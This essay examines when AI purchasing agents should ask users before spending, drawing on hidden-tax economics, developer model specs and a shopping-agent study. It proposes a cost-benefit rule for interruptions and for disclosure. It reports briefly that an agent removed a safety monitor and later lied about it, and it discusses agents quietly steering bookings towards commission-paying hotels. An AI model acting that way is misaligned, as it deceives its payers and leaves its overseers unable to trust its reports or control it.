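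A single spending rule treats a well-described, returnable pair of shoes the same as a final-sale bargain from an unknown seller. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) instead consider each purchase individually, and distinguish how well the product fits the user's preferences from the furthest step the agent may take without asking. A user may still want to approve a product that matches their taste perfectly.

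They created 270 cases from fifteen basic situations, ten involving clothes or shoes and five involving hotels. The fashion cases drew on real shoppers' review histories, such as that of someone who often complained about fit. In the most favourable version of each, the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled their main concern, the price was normal, and the item was returnable and plentiful. Other versions changed one or more of these details.

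Fifteen annotators imagined themselves as the customer and chose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically", giving 1,110 answers in total. Even in the most favourable cases, 37 of 63 answers were against buying automatically, with 33 choosing "confirm first" and four choosing "don't buy". This fits a large consumer survey cited by Shimizu and colleagues, in which 74% of people were willing to delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let AI complete a purchase by itself.

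Sixteen AI models then decided what to do in the same kinds of cases. The researchers gave them five standing instructions, ranging from buying only if confident (and otherwise asking) to "don't bother checking with me".

When the user had set a limit of $100 for an item, the models given any of the three more permissive instructions went ahead in 91% to 99% of cases at prices of $12, $35, $60 and $90, but in only 0.4% at $120. Under a more cautious instruction, the price also mattered below the limit. For fashion, the rate fell from 72% at $12 to 49% at $90.

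Annotators disagreed about whether they wanted to hear about an expensive purchase that was within the limit. When two of them judged the same case of this kind, they gave the same answer only 39% of the time.

They agreed much more about items that couldn't be returned, where nearly everyone wanted the agent to confirm first. The models held back on such items when the instruction was cautious. Under the most permissive instruction, they held back in only 17% of fashion cases and 10% of hotel cases.

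Some of this behaviour is obedience, because a model that buys something after its user tells it not to check is following instructions. Shimizu and colleagues compared the model's behaviour with the same human answers whichever instruction it had received, so their figures probably overstate how often a model would exceed what that user wanted. But someone who tells an agent to take care of the shopping may not have been thinking about final-sale items.

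### A separate check for missing evidence

The models sometimes bought an item even though the product information was missing or contradictory on the point the shopper cared about. In 60% of these purchases, the model had already recorded that the evidence was inadequate.

Shimizu and colleagues therefore added a second, cheaper model that reviews each purchase before it goes through. This model is given only the shopper's known concern and the product information. For a shopper with wide feet, it checks whether anything in the description shows that the shoes are wide enough. If not, the agent has to ask the shopper before buying.

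Applied to the models' recorded decisions, the check stopped every purchase made on inadequate evidence, for all sixteen models and all five instructions. It also produced far fewer approval requests than an agent that confirms everything, with 181 instead of 657 under the most permissive instruction. It interrupted only 2% of purchases that had adequate evidence.

The checker succeeded partly because the researchers had deliberately created the gaps in the evidence that it had to find. They present it as a proof of concept and haven't tested it on real shops. The checker also doesn't check the price or the return policy, so it would pass a well-described $90 item that the buyer can't return.

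### Learning one person's limit

Since people disagree so much, Shimizu and colleagues also tried to learn each annotator's limit from that person's own answers. They used a simple statistical model that estimates how much someone cares about returnability, price and the other factors. After 30 to 40 answers, the model's predictions of whether someone would allow an automatic purchase were correct in 79% of new cases for the typical annotator, with a range of 61% to 93% across annotators.

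That result is useful but modest. In a related comparison, always guessing an annotator's most common answer was right about 68% of the time, while using the best combination of AI model and standing instruction for each person was right 72% of the time.

The statistical model did poorly when it was trained on clothes and tested on hotels, or the reverse. For the one annotator who judged all 270 cases, it predicted three-way answers correctly 83% to 91% of the time within the kind of shopping it was trained on, but only 31% to 32% of the time for the other kind. Someone might therefore have to answer a few dozen questions for each kind of purchase before an agent could learn their limits.

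The researchers also turned each annotator's pattern into a short written policy and gave it to the shopping models. Without the policy, the models made automatic purchases in 39% to 87% of the cases where the annotator hadn't allowed one, compared with 11% to 48% with it. But the share of permitted purchases that the models failed to make automatically rose from 15% to 36%. The policies came from the annotators' answers to the same cases, so this tests whether models follow a policy, not whether the policy would work in new situations.

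*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found something similar for personal data. Its system predicted users' permission choices with 66.9% accuracy without knowing their earlier decisions, and knowing one to four of those decisions improved accuracy by 10.8%. Users also became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. If the same applies to shopping, a limit that an agent has learned could be out of date after one bad purchase.

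The annotators in the shopping study were from the researchers' own professional and academic network, and two of them co-wrote the paper. Leaving those two out changes little, since in the most favourable cases the other annotators still withheld automatic purchase in 25 of their 45 answers. A bigger problem is that the annotators were role-playing, and nobody judged the same case again later. Shimizu and colleagues reasonably argue that random answers couldn't be predicted this well, but they can't tell how stable a person's limit is.

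Predicting that someone would agree is also different from getting their agreement. A friend who correctly guesses that I would lend him my car still has to ask before he takes it. An agent that is wrong about one purchase in five has even less excuse for not asking. Yan suggests that a system could notice a pattern in a user's approvals and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. The user would then at least have agreed to the rule.

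### What a spending limit agrees to

A spending limit avoids some of these problems because the user sets it. It also seems to work as a limit, because the models reliably stopped above it. Someone who gives an agent $100 and tells it to spend no more has a good idea of the most they could lose and has accepted that risk.

Setting a spending limit is weak evidence that a user agrees to each purchase below it. A person might set $100 as the most they would pay for running shoes but expect to pay about $60. They might also choose a high number so that the agent could complete the purchase, or keep the number the app suggested. An agent that treats $90 the same as $12 is treating the limit as approval of every price up to it. Consent also depends on knowing the cost, and a user who has only set a limit knows only the most they could be charged.

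What the limit applies to also matters. A limit of $100 per purchase would allow an agent to spend $900 on ten items at $90 each. Jenkins's automatic refills had the same weakness. A monthly limit would have stopped the spending sooner, though it wouldn't have shown whether the work was worth the money.

Asking for approval of every purchase does not protect consent well. Suppose an agent makes forty purchases of $8 and one of $90 in a month. If it asks about all 41, the requests look much alike, and the user may approve the $90 one as automatically as the others. If it asks only about purchases over $50, the $90 request stands out, but the user never sees a request for the other forty, which add up to $320. A seller who knew about the threshold could also split a $90 charge into two of $45, much as the rulers Puviani described divided a tax burden into many small levies.

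Nobody seems to have tested how closely people read an agent's requests when their own money is at stake. They might look more carefully at a $90 purchase than the testers looked at somebody else's files, since shoppers in Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's experiment were more attentive to larger taxes. But that experiment showed people one price at a time and asked them to think about it, whereas an agent's request may arrive while its user is at dinner.

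## When is it better for people not to see a cost?

People can be better off not seeing a cost. Shoppers who overlook a tax keep buying what they like instead of switching to something worse to avoid it, and a passenger who can't see the taxi meter may enjoy the ride more. Both arguments are stronger than they sound, but neither does much to justify a company hiding a charge for its own benefit.

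### A smaller tax that raises the same money

In *Sales Tax Not Included*, Goldin (2012) imagines a town where 500 people buy an orange every day and another 500 buy an apple, for $1 each. The town needs $40 a day from a tax on oranges. If it adds 10 cents to the posted price, 100 orange buyers switch to apples and the other 400 pay the $40. If nobody notices the tax, nobody switches, and a tax of 8 cents an orange is enough.

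To see who gains, suppose the 100 switchers value an orange at between 0 and 10 cents more than an apple, spread evenly across that range. The daily losses are then:

| | Posted tax of 10 cents | Unnoticed tax of 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people who buy oranges either way | $40 | $32 |
| 100 people who switch if they see the tax | $5 | $8 |
| Total loss to buyers | $45 | $40 |
| Revenue | $40 | $40 |

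As a group, the 100 are worse off with the unnoticed tax, because most of them pay 8 cents extra for an orange that isn't worth that much more to them. But the other 400 save more than the 100 lose.

This assumes that 8 cents is worth the same whatever people give up for it. The money has to come out of something else, as with the overlooked tax on a car. As Galle points out in *Hidden Taxes* (2009), it hardly matters if someone goes without a pack of gum at the end of the month, but it matters a lot if they can't pay the rent.

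Goldin's solution is to let people notice part of the tax. Suppose a family with $1,000 a month to spend eats out ten times at $20 a meal. They eat out 1% less if the menu price rises by 1%, and also if their income falls by 1%. If the government simply took $18 from their bank account, they would eat out about 9.8 times. A tax on meals could raise the same $18 in these ways:

| | Tax per meal | Meals per month |
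|---|---|---|
| All of it in the menu price | $2.00 | 9.0 |
| None of it noticed | $1.80 | 10.0 |
| 37 cents in the menu price, $1.46 unnoticed | $1.83 | 9.8 |

With the whole tax on the menu, the family eats out less than they would if they had just lost $18. With none of it on the menu, they eat out more than that and have to cut too much elsewhere. The mixture gets it right. They respond to a fifth of the tax, so θ, the attention parameter, is 0.2. For a small tax, Goldin's formula comes to roughly

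best θ ≈ share of budget × income elasticity ÷ price elasticity

where the income elasticity is the percentage change in purchases when income changes by 1%. In the example, this is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1.

A fully visible tax is therefore never the most efficient, and a completely unnoticed one is best only if people would buy the same amount whatever their income. Taxes on luxuries and on major expenses such as petrol should be more visible than taxes on goods that people can easily swap for others.

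The formula can give a much lower θ than Goldin's own illustration suggests. He supposes that the best θ for chocolate is 0.67. A government could achieve this by including a third of the tax in the posted price and adding the rest at the till, if shoppers respond to half of the tax added there. But if the price and income elasticities are both 1, 0.67 would be the best θ only if a household spent two thirds of its budget on chocolate. For shampoo that takes up 0.2% of a budget, with a price elasticity of 1.6 and an income elasticity of 1, the best θ is about 0.001.

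An ordinary sales tax is far more noticeable than that. Goldin suggests a government could get closer to the ideal by combining a visible subsidy with a larger, less visible tax. Gabaix and Laibson's hotel does much the same with its cheap rooms and expensive parking.

None of this applies to a tax that is supposed to change behaviour. A soft drink tax that shoppers overlook will raise money but won't do much to reduce obesity.

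### Who ends up paying

Galle hopes that hidden taxes could let a government redistribute far more money without discouraging high earners from working. Whether that is possible depends on why people ignore a tax.

Galle gives the example of a shopper who would pay up to $2.00 for a comb with a posted price of $1.89. A 6.5% sales tax brings the total to $2.01. Working out the tax would save him only a cent, so it is reasonable for him to ignore it. If most people ignore taxes for this reason, they will start paying attention once a tax gets large, so hidden taxes can't raise much money. More of the money they do raise should come from the rich, who have less reason to worry about a few dollars.

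People might also ignore a tax because they can't calculate it or keep several charges in mind at once. Even a large tax could then stay hidden, but Galle expects more of the burden to fall on people who have less education and can't afford advice. So hidden taxes large enough to pay for a lot of redistribution may also take more from the poor.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's finding that people are more attentive to larger taxes fits the comb example better. So does a study of cigarettes by Goldin and Tatiana Homonoff. High- and low-income smokers both cut down when a tax raised the posted price, but only low-income smokers did so when a tax added at the till went up. That is reassuring about cigarettes, but poorer smokers may watch cigarette prices more closely than shampoo prices.

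Galle admits that hidden taxes amount to "government by deception," but he thinks the main danger is that officials will misuse the money. He therefore proposes strict disclosure of government spending and penalties for corruption. A government could also tell voters exactly how much tax it collects and who bears it, without saying which payments the money comes from.

He also doubts that hidden taxes make governments grow. He argues that people who notice a tax may fight it harder because they know others haven't noticed it and can't be relied on to campaign against it. That is possible, but Finkelstein's results suggest that drivers who noticed rising tolls did not stop the increases.

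Gamage and Shanske are cautious about the evidence but still favour lower market salience in most cases. They expect people to learn from experience that their money runs out sooner and to adjust their budgets, even if they never work out that a tax is the reason. This would solve much of the rent problem. Goldin finds this plausible but notes that it lacks empirical support. Gamage and Shanske accept that people may not learn to adjust for rare purchases or for taxes that come due long after the purchase.

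Gamage and Shanske conclude that democratic values don't favour either more or less political salience. Their reason is that voters judge taxes by comparing them with their income before tax, which itself depends on what government does, so the comparison has no correct starting point. This conclusion seems too strong, because a voter who doesn't know that a toll has risen from $1 to $1.25 lacks useful information, though it may be impossible to say exactly how aware of the toll voters should be.

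### Equality, efficiency and honesty

In *Tax Salience*, Craig and Sher (2026) treat honesty as a goal in its own right. In their model, people differ only in their wages. The government taxes all earnings at one rate and returns the money in equal shares. Everyone underestimates the rate, perceiving only the same fraction θ of it. If θ is 0.5, they act as if a 40% tax were 20%.

Suppose the average person earns $100,000 when everyone sees the full 40% tax, and earnings rise by 0.25% when people think they keep 1% more of each dollar. If θ falls to 0.5, people earn about 7.5% more. The average earner loses the equivalent of about $700 by working more than is worthwhile for them, but everyone's share of the revenue rises by almost $3,000. Someone who earned $1 million loses about $7,200 through overwork and gets the same $3,000, so they end up worse off.

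When a tax is close to fully visible, making it slightly less visible benefits everyone, including the highest earners. As visibility (θ) falls further, some of the highest earners start to lose, but total welfare keeps rising, at least if the government sets the best tax rate for each level of visibility. Welfare can rise even when some people lose because Craig and Sher count extra money as worth more to people who have less.

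They then divide welfare into efficiency and equality. Efficiency is average consumption minus the cost of the effort people put in. An equality score of 0.8 means that 80% of this amount, shared equally, would produce as much welfare as the actual distribution. The "price of equality" is how much efficiency the government must give up for a little more equality, and it rises as the tax becomes more visible.

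A less visible tax therefore always leads to more equality. Efficiency may rise or fall, because a government that can redistribute with less loss of efficiency will redistribute more, which may offset the gain. Craig and Sher ran simulations based on American household incomes. When the government cared a lot about inequality, efficiency fell steadily as the tax became more visible. In one version where it cared very little, efficiency fell until θ reached about 0.55 and then rose.

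So a rule requiring honest taxes would not be neutral between rich and poor. Craig and Sher don't say whether the rule's benefits would outweigh its harms. They count a hidden tax as dishonest only if the government obscures it deliberately, and they give two kinds of reasons to object to such a tax. It may be wrong for a government to exploit its citizens' misunderstandings, even when the citizens benefit. Dishonesty may also damage trust in ways that the model leaves out. If trust is the only concern, honesty and welfare don't deeply conflict, and the model should have included the damage to trust.

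The case for hiding the tax also depends heavily on how officials spend the revenue. If they wasted the extra money, the average earner in the example would lose $700 and get nothing in return. The model also leaves out differences in attention between people, which Taubinsky and Rees-Jones showed make inattention more harmful.

### The pain of paying

People may also have their own reasons for not wanting to see a cost. Prelec and Loewenstein (1998), in *The Red and the Black*, argue that people often feel an immediate "pain of paying", for example when watching a taxi meter, that spoils some of the pleasure of what they buy. But they also say that people need to know what they are paying to spend their money well. A park that charges at the gate reminds visitors what it costs, but a tax-funded one is probably more pleasant to enter.

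People who pay in advance see the price when they decide and can then stop thinking about it. Prelec says in MIT Technology Review's *Spending More and Enjoying It Less?* that people claim they would rather prepay for some things, such as holidays, even when it doesn't save them any money.

This may also help explain why people tend to prefer a flat rate paid in advance to paying as they go, as Collins notes in *Payments*. Someone who pays $20 a month for an AI service but uses only $15 worth of tokens pays $5 extra. We can't tell from their choice of plan whether they consider that a fair price for not having to think about every request or whether they expected to use the service more.

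Choosing a flat rate is also different from wanting the company to hide a charge. A flat-rate customer knows the total beforehand and pays nothing more for another request, whereas each request on a hidden meter adds to the bill.

### A company that hides its own charge

Nobody seems to have tested these arguments on AI services, so applying them is inference.

The town in Goldin's example charges 8 cents because it needs only $40. A company has no such revenue target, so it could keep charging 10 cents and collect $50, or raise the price further, as toll authorities did when drivers stopped noticing the tolls. Competition might force it to give some of the money back through a lower advertised price. But as in the hotel example, customers who know how to avoid the hidden charge would benefit most. For an AI service, those might be large firms whose finance departments check every bill.

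A tax also moves money from one person to another, whereas some of the price of a token pays for computing. Suppose an agent spends $5 worth of computing on a task that is worth $1 to its user. If the user overlooks the charge and lets the agent continue, $4 is wasted. The company's profit margin is more like a tax, and customers who overlook it might use an amount of the service closer to the efficient one. But the company keeps that money, whereas the government in Craig and Sher's model returns all the tax it collects.

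It also matters whether the company could publicly defend hiding the cost. The philosopher John Rawls thought that principles of justice should satisfy a publicity condition, meaning that people could know about them and still accept them. He had in mind the basic rules of a society, not individual prices, but the same test works for hidden costs.

A sales tax can pass this test. Most of the Californian shoppers knew the rate and still overlooked the tax at the shelf, so a government could explain the policy openly without ruining it. Goldin thinks that fully informed voters might choose a tax they will partly overlook.

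The hotel commission does much worse, because an agent's maker would have to tell customers that the agent books the more expensive room because the hotel pays a commission, and that it hides this because they would otherwise choose the cheaper one. Few customers would accept that. Leaving out a running total is less clear-cut. A company could reasonably say that customers find the number distracting, if that is true and they can turn it on. The omission would be harder to defend if the company's reason was that people who see the total spend less.

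### A user who asks not to be bothered

Someone who tells an agent to order taxis without mentioning each fare is in a much better position, because they have decided for themselves whether they would be happier not knowing and don't have to trust a company's judgement. It doesn't matter that other people might be more attentive to fares, and nobody has to hide why the agent doesn't mention them. The request may well make their trip more pleasant.

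Hiding a cost from people works best when they have already made the important decision. A taxi passenger who has chosen a destination usually won't change plans because of the meter. Branden Jenkins, however, was deciding whether to keep spending each time he made a new request in his coding session. Not seeing the cost may have made his weekend more enjoyable, but he needed that information to decide when to stop.

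A request not to hear about small costs is also easy to interpret too broadly. A user who doesn't want to hear about $12 taxi fares hasn't asked the agent to delete the receipts or to hide a commission that the taxi company pays it. And an employee on a business trip can ask not to be told about costs, but the employer hasn't agreed not to see the bill.

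## When should an aligned AI system keep a tradeoff in view?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what the people it acts for would want. Such a system should interrupt a payer when asking would probably help them more than the interruption would burden them, and it should record other tradeoffs so that the payer can judge them later. AI developers have published rules that broadly support this approach, but the rules give little guidance on how large a cost has to be before the system should tell the payer about it.

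### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, the model and the user should agree before a complex task on what the model may do, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI suggests recording this agreement in a form with a field for the maximum cost. The agreement also needs an end time, after which the model does nothing more until the user confirms a new one.

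In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London without mentioning a budget. The model lists what it plans to book, proposes a total budget of $4,000 and asks whether to go ahead. The user knows the most they could spend before the model spends anything, but they get no estimate of the likely price, and the $4,000 is one item in a list of six.

OpenAI also tells the model to keep side effects small, including purchases and the tokens it generates. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything, but doesn't explain how to weigh a cost against an interruption.

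OpenAI bars its model from pursuing revenue or upgrades for OpenAI or other AI companies. If a user with little money needs only coding hints and help with emails, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI has said that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue. Other sellers have more freedom, and in another example a shop's assistant follows instructions to steer customers towards the shop's own products. Customers probably expect that from a shop, but they may not expect it from a travel assistant whose developer earns commissions. OpenAI's ban on seeking revenue doesn't clearly cover that case.

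OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision expanded the guidance on side effects. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI also made that guidance easier to override. It used to be a root-level principle, which nobody could override, and is now a user-level one.

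Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays the view of Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change could matter more when a company builds a product for other people. Under the 2025 definitions, developers can also override user-level principles, so the maker of a shopping agent might be able to tell it not to mention side effects. The honesty rules would still limit what the agent could say if its user asked.

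Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage on guessing what people want. The model should think about how a user might react to consequences they have overlooked, and may help them reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to share relevant information by default, although a company that builds a product on Claude may have legitimate business reasons to withhold some. The company can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against them. It isn't obvious whether leaving out a hotel commission is a legitimate restriction or turns Claude against the user. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to favour Anthropic's interests when giving advice. On long tasks, Claude should avoid stopping unnecessarily, but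 a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its main subject is human control, and it requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Applied to spending, this would mean that an agent that reaches its limit should stop rather than look for another way to pay. But a user can have control over an agent without being aware of its cost. Branden Jenkins could have stopped his coding agent at any time that weekend, but he didn't know what it was costing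 him.

These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### A rule for interrupting

The agent should interrupt if

p × L > c + a

Here p is the chance that the payer would choose differently if asked, and L is the loss they would avoid by doing so. The term c is the direct harm of the interruption, mostly lost time and irritation, and a is the harm of using up attention the payer will need for later requests.

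Suppose, using invented numbers, that an interruption takes a minute of the payer's time, worth 50 cents. Suppose also that careful answers to the agent's other questions this month would save the payer $200, and that each extra request makes a careful answer 0.25 percentage points less likely, which is about how fast Anthropic's testers got worse at stopping dangerous commands. Then a is also 50 cents (0.25% of $200), so an interruption has to save more than $1 on average to be worthwhile.

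| Purchase | Chance of a different choice (p) | Loss avoided (L) | p × L | Interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 phone case, returnable | 20% | $3 | $0.60 | No |
| $90 jacket, final sale | 20% | $60 | $12.00 | Yes |
| $15 monthly film service, counting one payment | 5% | $15 | $0.75 | No |
| The same service, counting payments until the customer would cancel anyway | 5% | $68 | $3.40 | Yes |

The payer is as likely to reject the phone case as the jacket. But if they don't want the case, they lose only the trouble of returning it, whereas they can't return the jacket, which may be worth just $30 to them.

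For the film service, whether the agent should ask depends on what it counts as the loss. If it looks at each renewal separately, it will never ask, because a 5% chance of wasting $15 is too small to justify bothering the customer. But a customer who has lost interest will typically go on paying for months. Einav and colleagues' average estimate of how often people reconsider a subscription puts the loss at $68, which makes asking worthwhile.

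The system doesn't need to ask the customer every month whether they want to cancel. If they watched a film last night, there may be only a 1% chance that they do, so the expected saving from asking is 68 cents. If they haven't opened the app for two months, the chance may be 50%, and the expected saving is $34.

In practice, p is the hardest number to estimate. Shimizu and colleagues correctly predicted individual shoppers' limits about four times in five, which is far too inaccurate to distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% one. This doesn't matter for the jacket, because asking is worthwhile as long as p is above 1.7%. For the film service, the break-even point is about 1.5%, so a small error could change whether asking is worthwhile. The rule is therefore most reliable for large, irreversible losses, which is also where mistakes do the most harm.

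The table assumes that the payer reads every request. If they read only one in seven and approve the rest automatically, the benefit of asking falls to about $1.70 for the jacket and about 50 cents for the film service, and only the jacket is still worth asking about. So an agent should ask an inattentive payer fewer questions, even though that payer makes more mistakes.

Sometimes the agent can reduce the loss instead of asking. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has the model offer to archive them so the user can get them back. A shopping agent could similarly prefer a seller that accepts returns if the price is about the same. This is particularly useful when the payer is asleep or the deal is about to expire.

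### Where the rule falls short

The rule works badly for small, repeated costs. Suppose an agent orders forty meals in a month at $8 each, and each time there is a 10% chance that the payer would have refused and saved $4. The expected saving is 40 cents a meal, so the agent never asks. Over the month, the expected avoidable loss is $16, while a single question about all the meals would cost about $1. The agent should apply the rule to groups of similar purchases as well as to single ones.

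Even that doesn't solve the problem completely. Someone might be happy with every one of those meals and still think $320 is too much to spend on takeaways. They wouldn't have chosen differently on any particular evening, so p was zero every time, but they still need to see the total because it may change what they do next month.

An interruption raises what Gamage and Shanske call market salience, because it affects the decision about a particular purchase. A record helps people judge whoever has been making the decisions, so it raises something like what they call political salience. The payer may need that information even if it comes too late to change any purchase.

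A record matters most when the system or its maker gains from the choice. For example, an agent might earn a commission by booking a $180 hotel room when an equally good one costs $150. If the chance that the guest would prefer the cheaper room is perhaps 90%, asking would save $27 on average. But the company that earns the commission also designs the software that estimates that chance. If the estimate is 3%, the expected saving is only 90 cents and the agent says nothing. An agent should therefore disclose a conflict of interest regardless of the formula's result.

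An AI booking agent should disclose the conflict of interest when a hotel pays commission, even if a room at the alternative hotel costs the same $150. One booking at a hotel that pays commission is not suspicious. But suppose the agent chooses between two equally good and equally expensive hotels twenty times, and picks the one that pays commission eighteen times. An agent with no preference would pick it that often only about once in 5,000 sets of twenty bookings. The payer can spot the pattern only if the record shows which hotels paid a commission and which alternatives the agent passed over.

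The agent shouldn't be the only one keeping this record. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a safety monitor and later lied about it. A bank's list of card payments is much harder for an agent to alter, but it doesn't show what else the agent could have bought, so a good record would combine the bank's list with the agent's own record.

The rule also needs to use the preferences of whoever is paying. An employee who collects loyalty points might always choose the $180 room, while the employer would nearly always choose the cheaper one. If the agent considers only its user's preferences, p is close to zero. In OpenAI's London example, the traveller approves the budget, and nothing indicates whether an employer is paying. The 2025 Model Spec describes the scope of a task as an agreement between the model and the user, which leaves out a payer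 who isn't the user.

An employer can set a hotel policy in advance and read the itemised bill afterwards, so the agent should interrupt only when a booking falls outside the policy. The employer also doesn't need to know everything about a booking. It has a good reason to know that a room cost $30 more than the alternative, but not that the employee wanted to be near a particular clinic.

The last difficulty is that people value things differently. Suppose a seller offers $10 off in exchange for a phone number. Half the customers don't mind, while the other half would pay $50 to avoid the calls. For a customer the agent knows nothing about, p is 50% and L is $40, so asking is worth $20 on average. But OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the model to assume that users generally have the goals of an average, reasonable person, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. That assumption works for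 common preferences, such as not wanting to change planes twice, but it works badly here because customers are evenly split and there is no typical one.

Some tradeoffs are also hard to express in dollars. A customer may refuse to buy from a company because of how it treats its workers, and may feel that no discount could make up for it. The agent can't calculate L for this customer, but it can ask once and remember the answer. One question about phone numbers could cover hundreds of later purchases, so the question is worth asking even if the first discount is tiny.

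### Choosing a form of display

An agent can show costs at different times, and what the payer can do about them changes accordingly.

| Form | What the payer can do with it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the work | Choose another approach | Costs that nobody can predict |
| Limit during the work | Cap the possible loss | Waste below the limit |
| Itemised statement afterwards | Dispute a charge, change the rules or leave | Money already spent |
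| Alarm when a pattern changes | Look into something they had stopped watching | Costs that were always too high |

A plan is most useful when there are real alternatives. The London traveller would learn more from "probably $2,600, and never more than $4,000" than from the maximum alone, and even more from seeing that flying a day earlier would save $500. For work billed by the token, an honest estimate may be a wide range. If a coding task could cost from $5 to $80, the user can see from the range that they should set a limit.

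Limits need a time period as well as an amount, as Jenkins's automatic refills showed. They can also cause trouble if the agent reaches them halfway through a task. An agent with $1,000 for a trip might spend $800 on a nonrefundable flight and then find that the cheapest hotel costs $400. It should check the price of the whole trip before making any nonrefundable payment.

An itemised statement is useful only if someone reads it. Finkelstein couldn't tell whether monthly toll statements slowed the rise in tolls. But people other than the payer can read the statements too. A finance department can check a thousand employees' bills, and a consumer group can compare statements from many volunteers to see whether an agent favours certain sellers. To allow these checks, the statement should list who received the money, any commission, the main alternatives, and the permission the agent relied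 on.

Alarms suit people who have chosen not to watch their spending, but they can miss gradual changes. An alarm that goes off whenever spending rises by 20% from one week to the next will never catch spending that grows by 5% a week, although that spending will double in a little over fourteen weeks. The alarm should therefore also compare current spending with the amount the payer last approved. It should track usage too, because a forgotten subscription costs the same every month even after the customer stops using it.

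Some products already combine several controls. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of its always-on agents, called dots, can define what an agent can do on its own and write custom rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the agent acts. These controls mostly apply beforehand, but a person who hands over work for months will also need to review what the agent did.

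### Objections to showing costs

One objection is that displaying a cost itself influences people, which is true. "40 cents per request" and "$80 a month" can describe the same spending, and the second will probably worry more people. A running total may also put someone off useful work, because it shows the $5 they have spent on tokens but not the afternoon they have saved.

Leaving out the total also influences people, as StubHub's experiment with showing fees late in checkout found, so an agent can't avoid the problem by staying silent. It can reduce the problem by showing the benefits it can estimate alongside the costs, and by giving the same details for every option. An agent that mentions one hotel's cancellation fee but not the other's is steering the user, even if everything it says is correct. A useful test is the publicity condition from the previous section, that a company should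 be able to explain why it chose a display without making customers want to turn it off.

Another objection is that it is paternalistic to keep showing people costs they have asked not to see. The objection is right about interruptions if the payer knows roughly what they are giving up. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the model may push back politely but should respect the user's final decision. An agent that has warned someone once about expensive taxis should not warn them again.

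That doesn't require deleting the record, since a statement won't bother people who don't open it. A person may not want a record at all, for instance because someone else could read it. If they are the only payer, they should be able to have it deleted.

A user who lets an AI system pay $12 fares without mentioning them hasn't agreed to the same silence about a $95 fare, and the user's wishes may change. An end time, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 rules, would help because the permission would expire unless the user renewed it. Renewing it once a year would take about a minute, and most subscriptions have no such end date.

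The third objection is that companies that show costs will lose customers to competitors that hide them. This is the hardest objection to answer because it may well be true. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI justifies giving developers broad freedom partly by trusting that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example gives a reason to doubt that competition also penalizes companies for hiding costs, since a rival may gain nothing by exposing them.

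Still, the objection is weaker for some forms of display than for others. Business customers want itemised statements and spending limits, so a company can offer both without losing many of them. Showing every user a running total is riskier for sales. A rule that binds all competitors, like the American rule on ticket fees, would work better there than relying on companies' good intentions.

A company like OpenAI or Anthropic could also do part of this itself, because many competing products run on the same model. If developers couldn't override a rule that the model must disclose commissions, no travel app built on that model could gain an advantage by hiding them. But developers could switch to a model without the rule, so this would work only if the main model makers adopted similar rules or switching was expensive. However, OpenAI's latest revision made its guidance on side effects easier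 to override.
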